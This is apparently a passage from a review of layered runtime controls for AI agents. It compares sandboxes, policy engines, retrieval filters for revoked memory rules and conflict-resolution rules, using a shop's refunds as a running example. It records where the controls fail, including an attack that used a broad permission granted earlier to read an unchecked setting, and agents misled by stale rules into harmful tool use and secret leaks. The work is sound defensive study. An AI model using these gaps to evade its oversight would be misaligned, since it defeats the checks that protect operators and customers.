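The later check reduced the number of times total spending exceeded the 24-hour threshold from 937.1 to 98.8. Besanson attributes this to the slowdown that the check triggers, and expects an ordinary policy engine with the same response to do about as well. SARC sent 160.2 cases to a person per run, compared with 133.8 for the policy engine. The simulation assumed, rather than measured, SARC's delay of 21 milliseconds per step.

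Besanson also simulated unreliable checks. When the checks missed 10% of violations and failed to run 5% of the time, 3.66 large orders went through. Multiplication gives almost the same answer, 26.8 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 3.9, so this result mostly follows from the simulation's assumptions.

| Design | Information it has | What it misses | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBouncer | System calls, web requests, the task and the tool call | Text written to files, harm after the run | Attack success cut from 99.41% to 10.59% | 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task, 0.25% of harmless calls failed |
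| Tether | System calls and the movement of labeled data | Harmful meaning, details of background processes and databases | All 344 attack sessions in scope blocked | 4.7% of harmless sessions blocked, slowdown not measured |
| Brown's tool sandboxes | Possible effects in the tool's code, actual files and sites | Effects inside databases and web services | All three harmful cases blocked | No harmless case blocked, no timings, developers must edit their tools |
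| SARC | The action before, during and after it runs | Violations that its rules don't describe | No unapproved large orders, in simulation | 160.2 cases per 1,000 orders sent to a person, delay assumed |

### A check before the agent decides

A check can also come earlier, when the agent reads the information it will act on. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) studied this in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, using agents that store facts and rules in long-term memory. When a rule changes, some memory systems mark the old version as revoked but keep it. If a search returns the old rule, the agent may follow it.

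In one experiment, each memory system held a revoked rule that allowed a harmful action and a newer rule that forbade it. In two setups, the search returned both rules and always ranked the revoked one higher. Agents took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. A filter that removed revoked rules from the search results reduced this to zero. Telling the model to ignore outdated rules reduced it only to 37.2%, because the text the model received didn't show which rule was outdated.

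They then gave the agents simulated tools and compared the filter with a guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands. Each defense had 360 runs:

| Defense | Runs with dangerous tool use | Runs that leaked a secret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 (17.2%) | 9 |
| Guardrail on tool calls | 62 (17.2%) | 7 |
| Filter at retrieval | 8 (2.2%) | 0 |

The guardrail refused commands in only nine runs, and the agents didn't get around any of those refusals. It failed because the revoked rules led agents to take actions it didn't classify as dangerous. The count of dangerous tool use may include calls that the guardrail refused, but excluding all nine runs would still leave 53 (14.7%).

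Shen and colleagues conclude that the check belongs at retrieval, which is right for this guardrail, but their result doesn't show that a check on tool calls can't work. Placement matters mainly because it determines what information a check has. This guardrail had a rule about dangerous commands but not the organization's current policy. Suppose a shop lowers its refund limit from $500 to $100, but its assistant still remembers the old limit and requests a $300 refund. A check that has the current limit would refuse the request, but one that only screens for dangerous commands would allow it.

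The retrieval filter also has a gap that a later check could cover. If an agent follows a revoked rule and stores its decision in memory, the memory system treats that decision as current. When the researchers stored such decisions directly, the next agent took the harmful action in 71.6% of runs despite the filter. When the memory system processed the agent's notes in its usual way, it kept few of them, and the rate was 7.5%.

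In another experiment, when one agent made a mistake, a second agent acting as reviewer usually made it too. The first agent carried out a task, and the reviewer, which had access to the same memory, answered a separately worded question about the same policy. The first agent chose the harmful action in 354 of 810 runs and the reviewer in 358. Both were wrong in 341 runs, compared with about 156 expected if their mistakes had been independent. The agents in each run also appear to have used the same model, which may explain some of the overlap. With the filter on every search, neither agent made the mistake. The shop would likewise gain little from a second agent that reviews refunds using the same outdated rules.

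### How layers interfere

If two layers produce conflicting results, the agent may not understand what happened. For example, if the harness allows a script but the operating system denies one of its file operations, the agent gets a permission error without a reason and may try again. AgentBouncer adds a summary of its denials to the tool's output so that the agent can choose another approach. Some conflicts are harmless. In the attack tests, 78.95% of AgentBouncer's mistaken denials stopped programs from looking up user names, so commands that list files showed user numbers instead of names.

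Two layers can also both charge the budget for the same action. If the harness and a gateway each deduct a $60 refund from a shared budget, the shop's budget falls by $120 for one payment. The simplest fix is to let only one layer deduct money and have the others read the balance.

A second layer that asks for approval again can overload the people who answer. In Besanson's simulation, two people take six minutes per request on average and are busy about 42% of the time. The standard queueing formula in the paper gives an average wait of 1.3 minutes. If a second layer repeats every request, they are busy 84% of the time and the wait rises to about 14 minutes. That is longer than the ten minutes after which Besanson's example system automatically refuses a purchase. Signed approvals like those in Fatmi's Faramesh could let the second layer verify the first approval instead of asking for another.

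A lower layer may also block something that an upper layer has already recorded as done. Suppose the harness records a refund as paid and tells the customer, but the network filter then drops the connection to the payment service, so the refund is never paid. In Tallam's design, every control reports whether it carried out the decision, and an action doesn't proceed if a required control fails. For low-risk actions, a slower control may finish later, with a rollback if it fails. The shop can't easily take back money that has reached a customer's bank, so every control should finish before a refund is sent.

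Refusing a step partway through a task can leave the task half finished. Adam and colleagues suggest treating all the tool calls for one user request as a transaction, so that either all their changes take effect or none do, but they haven't built this. Tether can discard a command's file changes if it refuses a later step. But it can't recall a web request it has already released, so if a command sends a permitted request and then does something forbidden, the request has still gone out.

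### Published rules for conflicts

Most of the published rules give priority to refusals. In Tether, one matching "deny" overrides any number of matching "allows". A policy can also require another policy, whose refusals nothing can override. It can borrow permissions from another policy too, but these apply only when none of the borrowing policy's own rules matches. Sistla and colleagues have machine-checked proofs that refusals keep this priority, that the order of the rules doesn't change the verdict, and that a refused action leaves the security labels unchanged.

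AgentBouncer stops at the first decision it finds, so the order of its checks matters. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then for a fixed rule, and only then for a broad permission that the language model granted earlier in the task. A specific refusal therefore takes precedence over a broad permission. But in one test, the model had allowed reading everything in a system folder, and an attack later used that permission to read a setting the model had never evaluated.

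Besanson covers conflicts between several agents that work together:

- **Hard limits:** An action goes ahead only if no agent's hard limit blocks it.
- **Overlapping costs:** If several agents attach a cost to the same violation, the system counts the highest cost, not the sum. This avoids counting one regulation twice.
- **Authority:** An agent that receives work from another can do only what every agent and person in the chain may do. If several people share responsibility for an action, all of them must authorize it unless the developer has specified otherwise.
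- **Competing escalations:** Regulatory rules come before contractual ones, and contractual ones before operational ones.

Besanson doesn't let a language model settle conflicts while the agents are running, because nobody could audit the result. The developer has to settle them in advance, or the system has to pass them to a person. In the shop, one agent might have to pay a refund within a day while another has to hold it for a fraud review. If nobody has decided which rule comes first, the refund waits for a supervisor.
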